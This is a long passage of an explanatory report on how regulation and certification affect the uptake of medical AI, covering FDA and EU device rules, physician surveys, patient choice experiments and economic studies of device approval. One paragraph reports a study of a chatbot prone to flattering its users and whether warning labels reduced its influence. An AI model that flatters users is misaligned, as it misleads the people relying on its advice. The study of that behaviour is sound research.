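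Both accounts can be defended, because the language model only handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan that the patient's doctor has set. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* does not mention a language model, lists no clinical studies, and treats the app as equivalent to an older insulin device. UpDoc shows that a company can get a language model into a cleared product, but not that the FDA would clear one to give its own medical advice.

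More ambitious products are still waiting for authorization. In late November 2026, the FDA gave breakthrough status to software that drafts radiology reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). That status gives the maker more help from the agency during review but doesn't allow it to sell the software.

The FDA has also let a few companies start selling before authorisation, through a pilot called TEMPO. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) explains that the agency does not intend to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, against the chosen makers. Their products must be for care that a Medicare payment scheme is expected to cover. Medicare payment and authorisation have usually gone together, but under TEMPO a company can benefit from the payment before its device has been authorised.

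One participant, Limbic, sells Unpacked, an AI voice agent that gives cognitive behavioural therapy by phone to Medicare patients with depression. Clinicians supervise the treatment, which excludes some people, including those with suicidal thoughts. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by a regulatory consultancy, describes a trial in which 227 volunteers had a session with a human therapist, a general language model or the same kind of model with Limbic's safety and reasoning software around it. Experts who didn't know which was which rated Limbic's version highest. They judged only single sessions, so the trial can't show whether patients recover.

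### What doctors say they want

The AMA surveyed 1,692 American doctors between 15 January and 2 February 2026 and reported that more than 80% use AI professionally, double the share in 2023. The exact figure, 81%, includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. Without them, the share is 72%, which is fairer to compare with 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* reports the 81% as current users, while TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* uses 72%.

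The average doctor reported 2.3 uses in 2026, up from 1.1 in 2023. The rise is large on either measure, although the survey changed slightly. The 2026 version listed 17 possible uses instead of 15 and counted some doctors who didn't finish it. The table shows the most common uses.

| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
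| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of this use is reading and writing, which usually needs no device certificate. Help with diagnosis, the use most likely to need one, grew by only five percentage points, while use for research summaries tripled.

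The AMA also asked doctors what would help them adopt AI. Validation of a tool's safety and efficacy by a trusted body, with monitoring over time, was very important to 66%. Privacy assurances from their own practice or hospital and its records supplier were very important to 70%. Including the next-highest rating raises these figures to 88% for validation and 86% for privacy assurances. Recommendations from leaders in their practice or specialty were very important to only 21%, and use by other doctors they knew to 19%.

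### Do doctors act on it?

Doctors' behaviour doesn't match these answers very well. Research summaries became their most common use of AI while there was still little independent evidence on the leading product. Colleagues may also matter more than doctors admit. Most of the British GPs who used an AI scribe had chosen it on a colleague's recommendation. That finding comes from a different country and tool, but it concerns what doctors had done, which is usually a better guide than what they say matters.

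Part of the gap may come from the survey question, which was about validation by "a trusted entity", not specifically by a regulator. When doctors said what evidence they look for, half chose peer-reviewed literature. OpenEvidence cites that literature in every answer and has licensing deals with the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA, so some doctors may feel that people they trust have already vouched for it. Those deals give the software good material, but they don't show that it uses the material correctly.

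Supporters of certification could reply that research summaries are the wrong test, because a doctor can check a summary and a certificate adds little. The same doctor might use AI for riskier tasks if a regulator had certified it. The low figure for help with diagnosis fits this argument, as does the example of the cautious buyer, in which a certificate was worth more when mistakes did more harm.

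However, doctors already use OpenEvidence, an uncertified chatbot, for some risky tasks. If 13.9% of the 270 million questions in the JAMA study were about diagnosis, clinicians asked it for help with diagnosis about 38 million times in two and a half years. They asked about treatment roughly 89 million times. Among doctors who considered AI help with diagnosis relevant to their work, 45% were already using it or expected to start by the end of 2026, although the FDA had not said how it would certify chatbots for this use.

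The reply is more convincing when software acts without a doctor checking each result, such as by changing a patient's medicine, than when a doctor asks a chatbot for ideas but still makes the decision. No FDA-authorised chatbot makes such decisions on its own, so there is no direct evidence on whether doctors would use one that did.

For those tasks, doctors may care more about liability than about certification. The AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it. Clear rules on liability came first, with 31% ranking them top, and more oversight of AI devices by bodies such as the FDA came third. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals are lobbying the FDA to hold developers responsible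 for the safety and performance of these devices.

Certification and liability cover together may not be enough to get an AI tool widely used. The AI eye exam LumineticsCore has both, yet American clinics rarely use such exams. An eye exam needs a camera and staff time, whereas a doctor can open OpenEvidence between patients.

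## Experiments on whether a certificate raises trust

Doctors told the AMA that they wanted a trusted body to validate AI tools, yet many of them use a chatbot without a certificate. Surveys of the public also record what people say they want, which may differ from what they do. *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of 982 American adults surveyed in 2023 said FDA approval of an AI eye-screening tool was important to them, though the answers varied by party and race. It is easy to call approval important when the question doesn't ask what you would give up for it. Experiments can measure how much difference approval makes.

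### How to read a choice experiment

In a choice experiment, researchers describe two tools and ask which one a person would use. They randomly set each tool's features, such as accuracy, price and whether a regulator has approved it, and repeat the question with new pairs. Because approval is random, the approved tools are on average as accurate and as cheap as the rest. If people pick them more often, approval must be the reason.

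The numbers in this example are invented, and people can also turn down both tools.

| Feature | Chosen without it | Chosen with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Doctor's recommendation | 37% | 55% | 18 points |
| Accuracy of 95% instead of 80% | 34% | 58% | 24 points |

Approval has half the effect of the 15-point gain in accuracy, so it is worth about 7.5 points of accuracy. On these figures, a maker that could afford only one improvement should work on accuracy, but the ranking depends on the range of accuracy the researchers test. If they had compared 95% with 90%, the effect of accuracy would have been about 8 points, which is smaller than the effect of approval.

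### Patients choosing between AI tools

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth photographs the rash and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs.

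| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a GP | +32.5 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a GP | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a GP | AI worse than a GP | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
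| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues describe above-specialist performance as nearly three times as important as FDA approval. That is right when the comparison is with an AI that performs worse than a GP, which few hospitals would knowingly buy. Going from GP level to above-specialist level adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), not much more than approval adds. So among tools at least as good as a GP, approval matters to patients about as much as a large improvement in performance.

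The Mayo Clinic has no legal power over medical devices, but its certification had the same effect as the FDA's approval. People seem to have responded to a name they respect, so a hospital could perhaps get much of the benefit without a regulator.

Every visit in the experiment involved AI, and respondents had to choose one. Their choices therefore show that approval can draw patients from one AI tool to another, but not that it would persuade people who otherwise avoid AI to use it. It might, since approval also raised respondents' ratings of how much they would trust each diagnosis.

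The experiment may also understate the effect of approval. Respondents already knew how well the AI performed, so approval gave them less new information. Real patients rarely know this and may rely on approval instead.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, found somewhat larger effects among 340 American patients. Each patient compared 16 pairs of information labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heart rhythm. Mentioning regulatory approval made people 19.3 points more likely to say they would trust the device, the largest effect of the eight features tested. It made them 13.3 points more likely to say they would use it, which put approval fourth, behind a doctor's oversight (17.9), evidence that the AI improved on usual care (15.6) and high accuracy (14.9).

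Approval raised willingness to use the device by 5.8 points among patients with low health literacy, compared with 19.9 points among those with high literacy. About 78% of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree, so the effect on the general public is probably smaller than the sample average.

### When people see only one tool

Patients seldom get to compare two AI tools. Several studies have instead asked people to rate a single tool with or without a label, and the results conflict.

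An early experiment, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated both from 0 to 100, read about a real Swiss label for trustworthy digital services, and then rated both again as if the AI had earned the label.

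| Average rating | Before the label | With the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

The larger gains at high stakes fit the idea that a certificate matters more when mistakes do more harm, but low-stakes ratings also had less room to rise. People still trusted a labelled high-stakes AI less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

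The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Everyone rated the AI before and after reading about the label, so participants could easily guess what the researchers were looking for, and some of the increase may have come from participants being polite.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, avoided this by showing each person only one version. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much to let an adviser invest. One group got an AI adviser with no quality information. A second got the same adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a testing organisation that Germans know from car inspections. A third read that mathematical methods had proved the AI correct, and a fourth got a human adviser.

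The certificate made no significant difference to trust or investment. Average trust was 3.16 out of 5 without it and 3.06 with it, and the average investment was €51,673 without it and €54,454 with it. The result for trust is more certain. Judging by the spread of the answers, the certificate is unlikely to have raised trust by more than about 0.1 points, whereas the 9.1-point rise in the Swiss study would be nearly 0.4 points on this scale. The true effect on investment could be anything from a fall of about €5,000 to a rise of about €10,000.

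This null result contrasts with earlier surveys cited by Tausch and colleagues, in which about 71% of people who had used robo-advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser.

The description of the certificate warned that it did not ensure that the AI worked correctly, which may partly explain the result. Real certificates rarely come with such a warning, though many should. But the same paper cites a 2024 study led by Wischnewski that found no effect from AI certification labels.

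By contrast, *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a label raised both trust and the intention to use AI. The first experiment also showed each person only one version, so the Swiss study's before-and-after design can't fully explain why some studies find an effect. That experiment had just 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. Labels that listed the principles behind them worked better than plain ones, and the effects held at both high and low stakes.

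A label's content may matter more than its presence, because a label that lists reassuring principles seems to raise trust, while one that states its limits may not.

### After people have tried the tool

Most of these experiments measure first impressions, but uptake depends on whether people keep using a tool. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a company summary of an online study with 644 participants, reports trust both before and after use. Participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Before they started, those who were told it was certified trusted it more (3.53 compared with 3.19). After they had used it, the certificate had no direct effect on trust, which depended mainly on how reliable the system had been.

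When a system performed badly, people felt more let down if it was certified, and this reduced their trust. But people using an unreliable system made better decisions if they thought it was certified, because they followed its correct advice more often. This is evidence about behaviour, although only in an online task.

In Tausch's experiment, too, investment returns changed participants' trust far more than the certificate had. Participants learned that their imaginary investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year.

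Trust ratings can also change without much change in behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people got advice from a chatbot prone to flattering its users. The more specific warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had little effect on how far the advice swayed people. The experiment tested warnings rather than certificates, but it is a reason to be cautious about any study that measures only trust.

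### Clinicians and hospital buyers

Patients usually use whatever their hospital has bought, so the views of clinicians and buyers matter more for uptake. Choice experiments have largely neglected what clinicians and buyers think about certification. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of health AI, and only three varied anything the reviewers classed as governance. Seven of the 27 included health professionals, and only one of those seven, with 109 Dutch trauma surgeons, included a governance feature.

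The reviewers found that effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 uses of AI. It mattered to every group, but clinicians also cared about how they interact with a tool and how fast it responds. Von Wedel and Hagist's *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (2022), a choice experiment with 114 German radiologists, found that saving time mattered most. The radiologists were willing to pay €5.16 more for large time savings than for small ones, but only €0.02 more for a tool from a scanner manufacturer than for one from their imaging software supplier.

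That experiment didn't include official approval among its features, so it can't show that radiologists don't care about approval. They may take it for granted, since a German hospital would normally expect a CE mark on any tool it considers. A clinician choosing among certified products is left to compare their speed and accuracy.

None of the 27 studies focused on the managers who buy software for hospitals. A choice experiment with them would be useful because they have more to lose than patients if a purchase goes wrong, and a certificate might protect them from blame. For now, the best evidence on buyers is their behaviour, such as adopting Epic's unauthorised sepsis model.

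### What people think approval means

A certificate can raise trust in things it does not cover. Tausch and colleagues describe research from the early days of online shopping on a seal that certified a website's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, although it did not cover product quality.

AI labels may cause similar confusion. In interviews for the Swiss study, only two of 12 people correctly understood what the label meant by "fair user interaction". The label covers security, data protection, reliability and fairness, but some interviewees noticed that it did not measure accuracy and worried that the label could lead to "blind trust".

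More troublingly, the smartwatch study suggests that mentioning regulatory approval may make patients feel better informed without helping them choose. When patients rated labels one at a time, mentioning approval roughly doubled the odds of a more favourable answer on whether the label gave them all the information they needed, while high accuracy made no difference. But approval did not significantly help them decide whether to use the device.

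Bracic and colleagues told people that the AI was "FDA approved", which many will take to mean that it has been shown to work. Most real AI devices have only 510(k) clearance, and the 11-point effect might well be smaller if patients knew the difference.

People don't necessarily treat a missing certificate as a warning. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Trust rose with each level, and people rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a medium label. A maker that expects a low rating therefore has good reason to avoid a voluntary label.

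Graded labels could also help hospitals in a way the CE mark does not, for example by separating the best eye-screening systems in the London test from the worst.

### From a choice on a screen to use in a clinic

One reason to take these experiments seriously is that people's hypothetical choices can predict their real ones. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices. But all 27 studies in their review used hypothetical choices, and none checked whether people later acted as they had said they would.

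People also can't respond to a certificate they never see. In the rash experiment, approval was one of six facts in a short table, but patients in a clinic may not even know that AI is involved. If, hypothetically, one patient in five noticed the certificate, the 11.1-point effect would shrink to about 2 points.

Certification might increase the use of certified tools without increasing the use of AI overall. De Almeida and colleagues found that seeing a labelled AI system made people trust unlabelled ones less and want to use them less. If a certified tool gained ten users but its uncertified rivals lost eight, total use would rise by only two.

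*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification of AI but concedes that it may not change behaviour if buyers don't care enough. It says that labels in other industries have mattered when market and policy conditions supported them. Heartflow faced such conditions, because insurers would pay only for an authorised product.

Clinics that offer the AI eye exam could run a better test without much difficulty. They could mention the exam's FDA authorisation in a random half of their invitations and compare how many patients in each half accept. This would measure whether a real certificate changes patients' use of a real device, but not whether it influences the manager who decides whether to buy the camera.

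## What stricter and looser device rules did to entry and delay

Clinics can test how patients react to an FDA-authorised eye exam only after its maker has paid for authorisation and waited for it. Other makers may have given up or gone to another country, and experiments and usage counts leave out the products they would have offered. Economists have tried to measure this loss by comparing devices under stricter and looser rules. Nearly all their evidence comes from medical devices in general, such as stents and contact lenses, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

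### The price of being first

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first maker to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA with the makers that followed. In approvals from 1977 to 2007, pioneers waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than followers. That implies a wait of about 21 months for a follower and 28 for a pioneer.

Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length costs more than 7% of the total spent bringing such a device to market. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, which describes an earlier draft, gives the same 7% as a share of the product's expected lifetime revenue. That would probably be a larger sum, so the figure is best read as a sign that the delay is expensive.

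In an online discussion hosted by IGERT, an American research training programme, Stern explained that the review process lengthens the first drug maker's effective monopoly but shortens the first device maker's, which reduces the advantage of being first with a device without eliminating it.

Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers. In the earlier draft, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. The longer wait may explain some of this, though inventing a new kind of device is expensive even before FDA review.

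For AI, the cause of the delay matters most. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a review of obstacles facing medical software, draws on Stern to distinguish uncertainty about how a product works from uncertainty about what an application should contain. A regulator can reduce the second kind by publishing clear instructions, without lowering its standards. One lawyer's remark that nobody wants to be the guinea pig suggests that makers of generative AI may be waiting for such instructions.

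Stern's comparison of approval times leaves out makers that gave up before approval, so the true burden on pioneers may be heavier than it suggests. It also covers premarket approval, which few AI devices go through. Most reach the market through 510(k) clearance, as successors to an existing product, so their makers are closer to the followers in Stern's comparison.

### Earlier access or better evidence

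A delay has some value if the maker uses it to test whether the product works. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, weighed that value against the drawbacks of waiting for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. The EU required evidence that a stent was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required evidence of effectiveness, usually from a large randomised trial. The data cover stent use from 2004 to 2013 at 372 American hospitals and 416 in five European countries.

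| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on the market at one time (average) | 11 | 39 |
| Different stents used by one hospital (average) | 5 | 8 |
| Stents with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Patients in those trials (median) | 1,313 | 280 |
| Total length of those trials (median) | 28 months | 19 months |

Stents sold in both Europe and the United States reached Europe 10 months earlier on average, or 17 months for the more advanced drug-coated models. But 81% of the models sold in Europe never reached the United States, and these made up 23% of the stents European doctors used. The wider choice mattered less in practice than the totals suggest, because European hospitals had more than three times as many models to choose from as American hospitals but used only three more.

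To see whether the extra American testing was useful, Grennan and Town studied stents already on sale in Europe, some of which were in American trials at the time. Over their first two years, European use of the stents in trials rose about 2.7-fold relative to the number of patients who got no stent, and became less volatile. Grennan and Town conclude that European doctors were learning from the American trials. One stent, CoStar, lost much of its European share when its trial went badly, which marketing can't easily explain.

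The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes use of the other stents as flat, but its figures show a rise of about 55%. The difference between the two groups is 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.34, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The explanation is still plausible, especially given what happened to CoStar.

Grennan and Town also built a model of how doctors choose between stents of uncertain quality. With no testing, the model predicts that 12.5% of patients who have the diagnostic procedure would get a stent. With European levels of testing, the figure is 24%, and another 18 months of trials would raise it to 29%. If the model is right, basic testing nearly doubles use. But these figures leave out the delay that testing causes, and the no-testing figure is an extrapolation, because both regions required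 some tests throughout.

When the model includes delay and the cost of trials, the best policy is to add 16 or 17 months of trials to the European requirements. This would bring them close to what the FDA already required and raise the total benefit to patients and makers by about 4% to 6%. The gain falls to between 1% and 3% after allowing for the fact that European doctors could learn from American trials without waiting for them.

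In a post for LSE, the two economists called the EU's later increase in clinical requirements a step in the right direction for stents, but urged care in applying their results elsewhere. Their sensitivity tests suggest that the results for AI may depend on how uncertain buyers are about quality. If doctors were only half as uncertain about the quality of new products, extra testing would be worth almost nothing. Buyers of AI seem to have good reason to be uncertain, since the CE-marked eye-screening systems in the London test differed so much.

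Software is also quicker to test than an implant because researchers can run it on thousands of stored images. If trials in the stent model produced information five times as fast, the best amount of extra testing would fall to between 9 and 11 months, and the gain would rise to roughly 13% to 15%. That supports asking AI makers for more evidence but not for a longer wait.

Hospitals could also learn after a product goes on sale. If they learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, products in the model would need no further trials before sale, and the total benefit would rise by 15% to 18%. Grennan and Town found almost no such learning for stents, because nobody was collecting the data systematically. AI software can record its own output, but many English trusts lacked the data to monitor their chest-scan tools, so hospitals won't automatically learn from using AI.

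The model assumes that testing does not affect the supply of inventions. If strict testing discourages firms from developing products, the optimal amount of testing calculated from the model is too high.

### When the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied that earlier stage using devices the FDA had moved to a lower risk class. Twelve types of device, including soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II, so their makers needed 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. Others, such as ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I, which generally requires no review before sale.

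Rogers compared each type of device with similar types that had not changed class. If patents rose by ten a year for a reclassified device and by four for its comparison group, he would attribute the difference of six to the rule change. This works only if the two groups were on similar paths beforehand, and Rogers found no sign that they weren't over the previous decade. He tried three comparison groups: devices with similar earlier records, devices for similar conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified later.

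| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but could be chance in the preferred comparison |
| Firms new to medical devices | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | Data for only 3 of the 12 types | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | Up, but could be chance | Down |

Before the change, each type of device attracted about 0.1 new firms a year, so the 600% rise took entry from roughly one new firm per decade to seven. Those few extra firms could still matter a lot to buyers who previously had one or two suppliers.

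The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. A draft of *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) estimated that new firms rose 200% after a move to Class I, compared with 72% in the current version, and that prices fell 25%. The direction is the same in both versions and deserves more confidence than any of the percentages.

The price result bears most directly on uptake, because hospitals and patients can afford more of a service when it is cheaper. It covers only 15 of the 56 device types in the main analysis of moves to Class I. Rogers used a language model to match devices to billing codes, but says the results hold when professional coders do the matching.

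The fall in serious adverse events is the most surprising result. Rogers thinks that fear of lawsuits partly replaced review in keeping makers careful. In the 1990s, a maker could often defend itself in court by pointing to its device's 510(k) clearance, and moving the device to Class I removed that defence. Safety improved mostly at large firms, which have the most to lose in court. Rogers found no detectable change in safety after a later round of reclassification, when the defence was already gone.

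This gives some support to the American doctors who ranked clear liability rules above more FDA oversight. But it doesn't show that regulators could safely stop reviewing AI. The FDA chose devices with good safety records to reclassify, and most were mature, like ventilator tubing. Rogers expects more risk if a regulator relaxes the rules while makers are still discovering how a device can fail. Medical chatbots are still at that stage.

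As in Stern's study, regulation seems to burden small firms most. The largest increases in innovation came from smaller companies that had less experience with the FDA.

### Could looser rules destroy demand?

Having more products to choose from will raise uptake only if buyers still trust them. Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors argued in 2010 that regulation can encourage firms to enter a market by boosting public confidence in new products. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, a bad product can drive customers away from its rivals too. Approval can prevent this by keeping bad products off the market.

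The cautious buyer from the worked example shows how this could happen. That buyer adopts a high-harm tool only if it has more than a 70% chance of working. Suppose a market has eight good tools and two bad ones, and the buyer can't tell which are which. The chance of picking a good one is 80%, so the buyer adopts. If looser rules let in four more bad tools, the chance falls to 8 in 14, or 57%, and the buyer refuses them all. The makers of the eight good tools lose their customers even though their tools haven't changed. Some may leave the market, which would lower the average quality further.

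The stent model supports part of this argument, because use falls by half in the model when doctors have no test results. Rogers's results count against it, because more firms entered after the FDA relaxed its rules. These findings can both be true if buyers need the FDA's reassurance for new kinds of product but not for familiar ones, such as ventilator tubing.

Sepsis alerts are harder to square with the argument, because hundreds of hospitals kept using them, including Epic's, after Epic's model did badly in the Michigan test. One well-publicised failure evidently doesn't always ruin a market. But those hospitals could test the model on their own patients, which someone choosing a health chatbot can't do.

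### Stricter rules in Europe

While the FDA was relaxing its rules for some older devices, the EU tightened its own. Its Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, has applied since May 2021. Under the previous directives, makers could place much of their medical software in Class I and certify it themselves. The new regulation's Rule 11 has largely ended that practice.

Makers of software that was in Class I under the old rules got a long transition. They can keep selling it until 31 December 2028 if they applied for a new certificate by 26 May 2024 and signed a contract with a notified body by 26 September 2024, according to Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. Some AI tools in European hospitals may therefore never have had an outside review, and the regulation has not yet had its full effect.

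The most detailed figures on delay come from a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade body. The table shows how long a notified body typically takes to assess a device's technical documents.

| Stage | Large companies | Small and medium-sized companies |
|---|---|---|
| From application to start of review | 6 months | 3 months |
| Review | 13.7 months | 14.3 months |
| Issuing the certificate | About 4 months | About 4 months |

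The stages add up to about 24 months for large companies, although the survey's overall average for medical devices is 19 to 22 months. Azamatov and colleagues note that the survey doesn't explain the mismatch. The companies also chose whether to take part, and those with the worst experiences had the most reason to reply. Their trade body wants lighter rules, but the complaint is not just lobbying, because the European Commission's own evaluation reached a similar conclusion.

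Large companies spend roughly 40% of the total time waiting for the review to begin or for the certificate to arrive after a positive decision. This waiting produces no evidence about whether the product works. In the stent study, most of the extra time went on recruiting patients for larger trials, which at least produced some evidence.

Reliable figures for the cost of European certification are harder to find, and American estimates have the same weakness as the European survey. Rogers cites averages of $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for premarket approval, but these averages come from a survey in which 204 mostly young companies reported their own FDA-related costs. A simple software update to an existing product surely costs far less.

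Some makers have withdrawn products because recertification would cost more than the products earn. The Commission has surveyed notified bodies and companies since 2023 and found that older and low-volume devices are the most affected. Its surveys don't measure how many hospitals lost a product they were using. A better count should be possible now that makers have to register their devices in EUDAMED, the EU's public database, a requirement that began in May 2026.

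European manufacturers also seem to be seeking their first approval outside the EU more often, according to a survey cited by Azamatov and colleagues. The United States is an obvious alternative. That would reverse the order Grennan and Town found for stents, which reached Europe first, and Europe would lose the early access that used to compensate for thinner evidence. But this is a single voluntary survey of companies that benefit if politicians worry about losing them.

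The same review cites an economic model in which three more years of patent protection for Class III devices would raise total development effort by 5.6%. This figure is the predicted effect of a hypothetical remedy, not a measure of the regulation's actual effect. It also has little bearing on AI software, which is rarely in Class III.

### The number of AI products on sale

The best evidence on AI itself comes from radiology products. Obuchowicz, Lasek and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology*, found that product development rose rapidly from 2017, peaked in 2020 and then levelled off. The EU regulation was due to apply in May 2020 before the pandemic delayed it by a year, so makers had a good reason to finish products in time to certify them under the old rules.

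The European register of radiology AI has barely grown since 2022, while more than half of the entries on the FDA's list of AI devices are newer than that. Europe's stricter rules probably slowed the arrival of new products, but we can't tell by how much from these counts, because the FDA's list covers every specialty and counts new versions separately, and takeovers have reduced the number of European companies.

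Market growth is also a poor guide to the effect of device rules. Azamatov and colleagues report annual growth of about 15% to 20% for digital health and wearables, much of which gets no outside review, compared with 4% to 8% for heavily regulated implants. Lighter rules may have helped, but young markets usually grow faster in percentage terms because they start small.

Stricter rules could reduce the number of products without reducing use. The Dutch radiology departments surveyed in 2022 were using about a sixth of the certified products. If stricter rules had kept another 50 off the market, most of those departments might not have noticed. The loss would be serious if one of the 50 had been much better or cheaper than anything on sale. That is more likely if the rules deter small firms with unusual ideas.

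### Where the European rules stand now

Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must still agree to the Commission's proposal to loosen the regulation before it becomes law. The proposal would change how the EU classifies software and introduce faster review for breakthrough devices and devices for rare conditions.

The law already sets deadlines for notified bodies. From 25 February 2027, these bodies will have 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the maker's quality system, 90 days to assess the technical documents and 20 days to decide and issue the certificate. Done one after another, these steps can take up to 260 days, or less than nine months. But the countdown can be paused a limited number of times in each phase, and setting deadlines doesn't give notified bodies more staff.

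From 2028, notified bodies must also publish how long their assessments take and what they cost. Those figures will be much better evidence than surveys of makers, but they will not cover products that nobody submitted.

The EU's AI Act treats AI in devices that need a notified body as high-risk, so moving software out of Class I also brings it under the Act's high-risk duties. Makers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Some of these duties overlap with the existing device rules.

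The Commission wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the high-risk requirements. Negotiators dropped the exemption from the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Council approved on 29 June 2026. AI devices remain high-risk, but makers have an extra year to comply, until 2 August 2028. That is less than five months before the deadline for recertifying older software, so some small companies must prepare for both at once.

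### Updating a certified model

Developers can often improve an AI model in weeks by retraining it on more data. If the model is part of a certified device, the maker must first decide whether the change needs new permission. In the United States, a change needs another 510(k) submission if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily meet that test, since its purpose is usually to make the model more effective.

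Suppose a maker finishes a better model every six months and waits ten months for each clearance, the average delay Rogers cites for 510(k) devices. By the time the FDA clears one version, the next has been ready for four months. The maker also pays for tests and paperwork each time, so it may save up small improvements or skip them.

In the EU, a notified body must approve substantial changes. Changes are harder for makers of software still sold under the transition. If they significantly change its design or intended purpose, it loses its transitional protection, and they need a full certificate under the new regulation before selling the improved version. The transition was meant to keep useful products available, but it also gives makers a reason to leave old models as they are.

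In 2022 Congress gave the FDA a way to approve some device changes in advance, through predetermined change control plans. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their risks and benefits. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without another application. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

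For example, the maker of a stroke detector could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing a new version only if it still catches at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Adding a feature that looks for brain tumours would need a new application, because the plan can't change the device's intended use.

Plans cost money to prepare and cover only changes the maker can foresee. They suit software that reads scans and gets better at that one job each year. A company that builds a medical chatbot on another firm's language model will find a plan harder to write, because it may not know what the next model will do differently. The AI Act makes a similar allowance for changes that a maker documents in advance, but the EU's device rules also still apply.

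Researchers could measure the benefit of a plan by comparing how often makers update similar devices with and without one. They would also need to check when hospitals install the updates, since many of Epic's customers were slow to switch to its better sepsis model even though they didn't have to wait for an FDA review.
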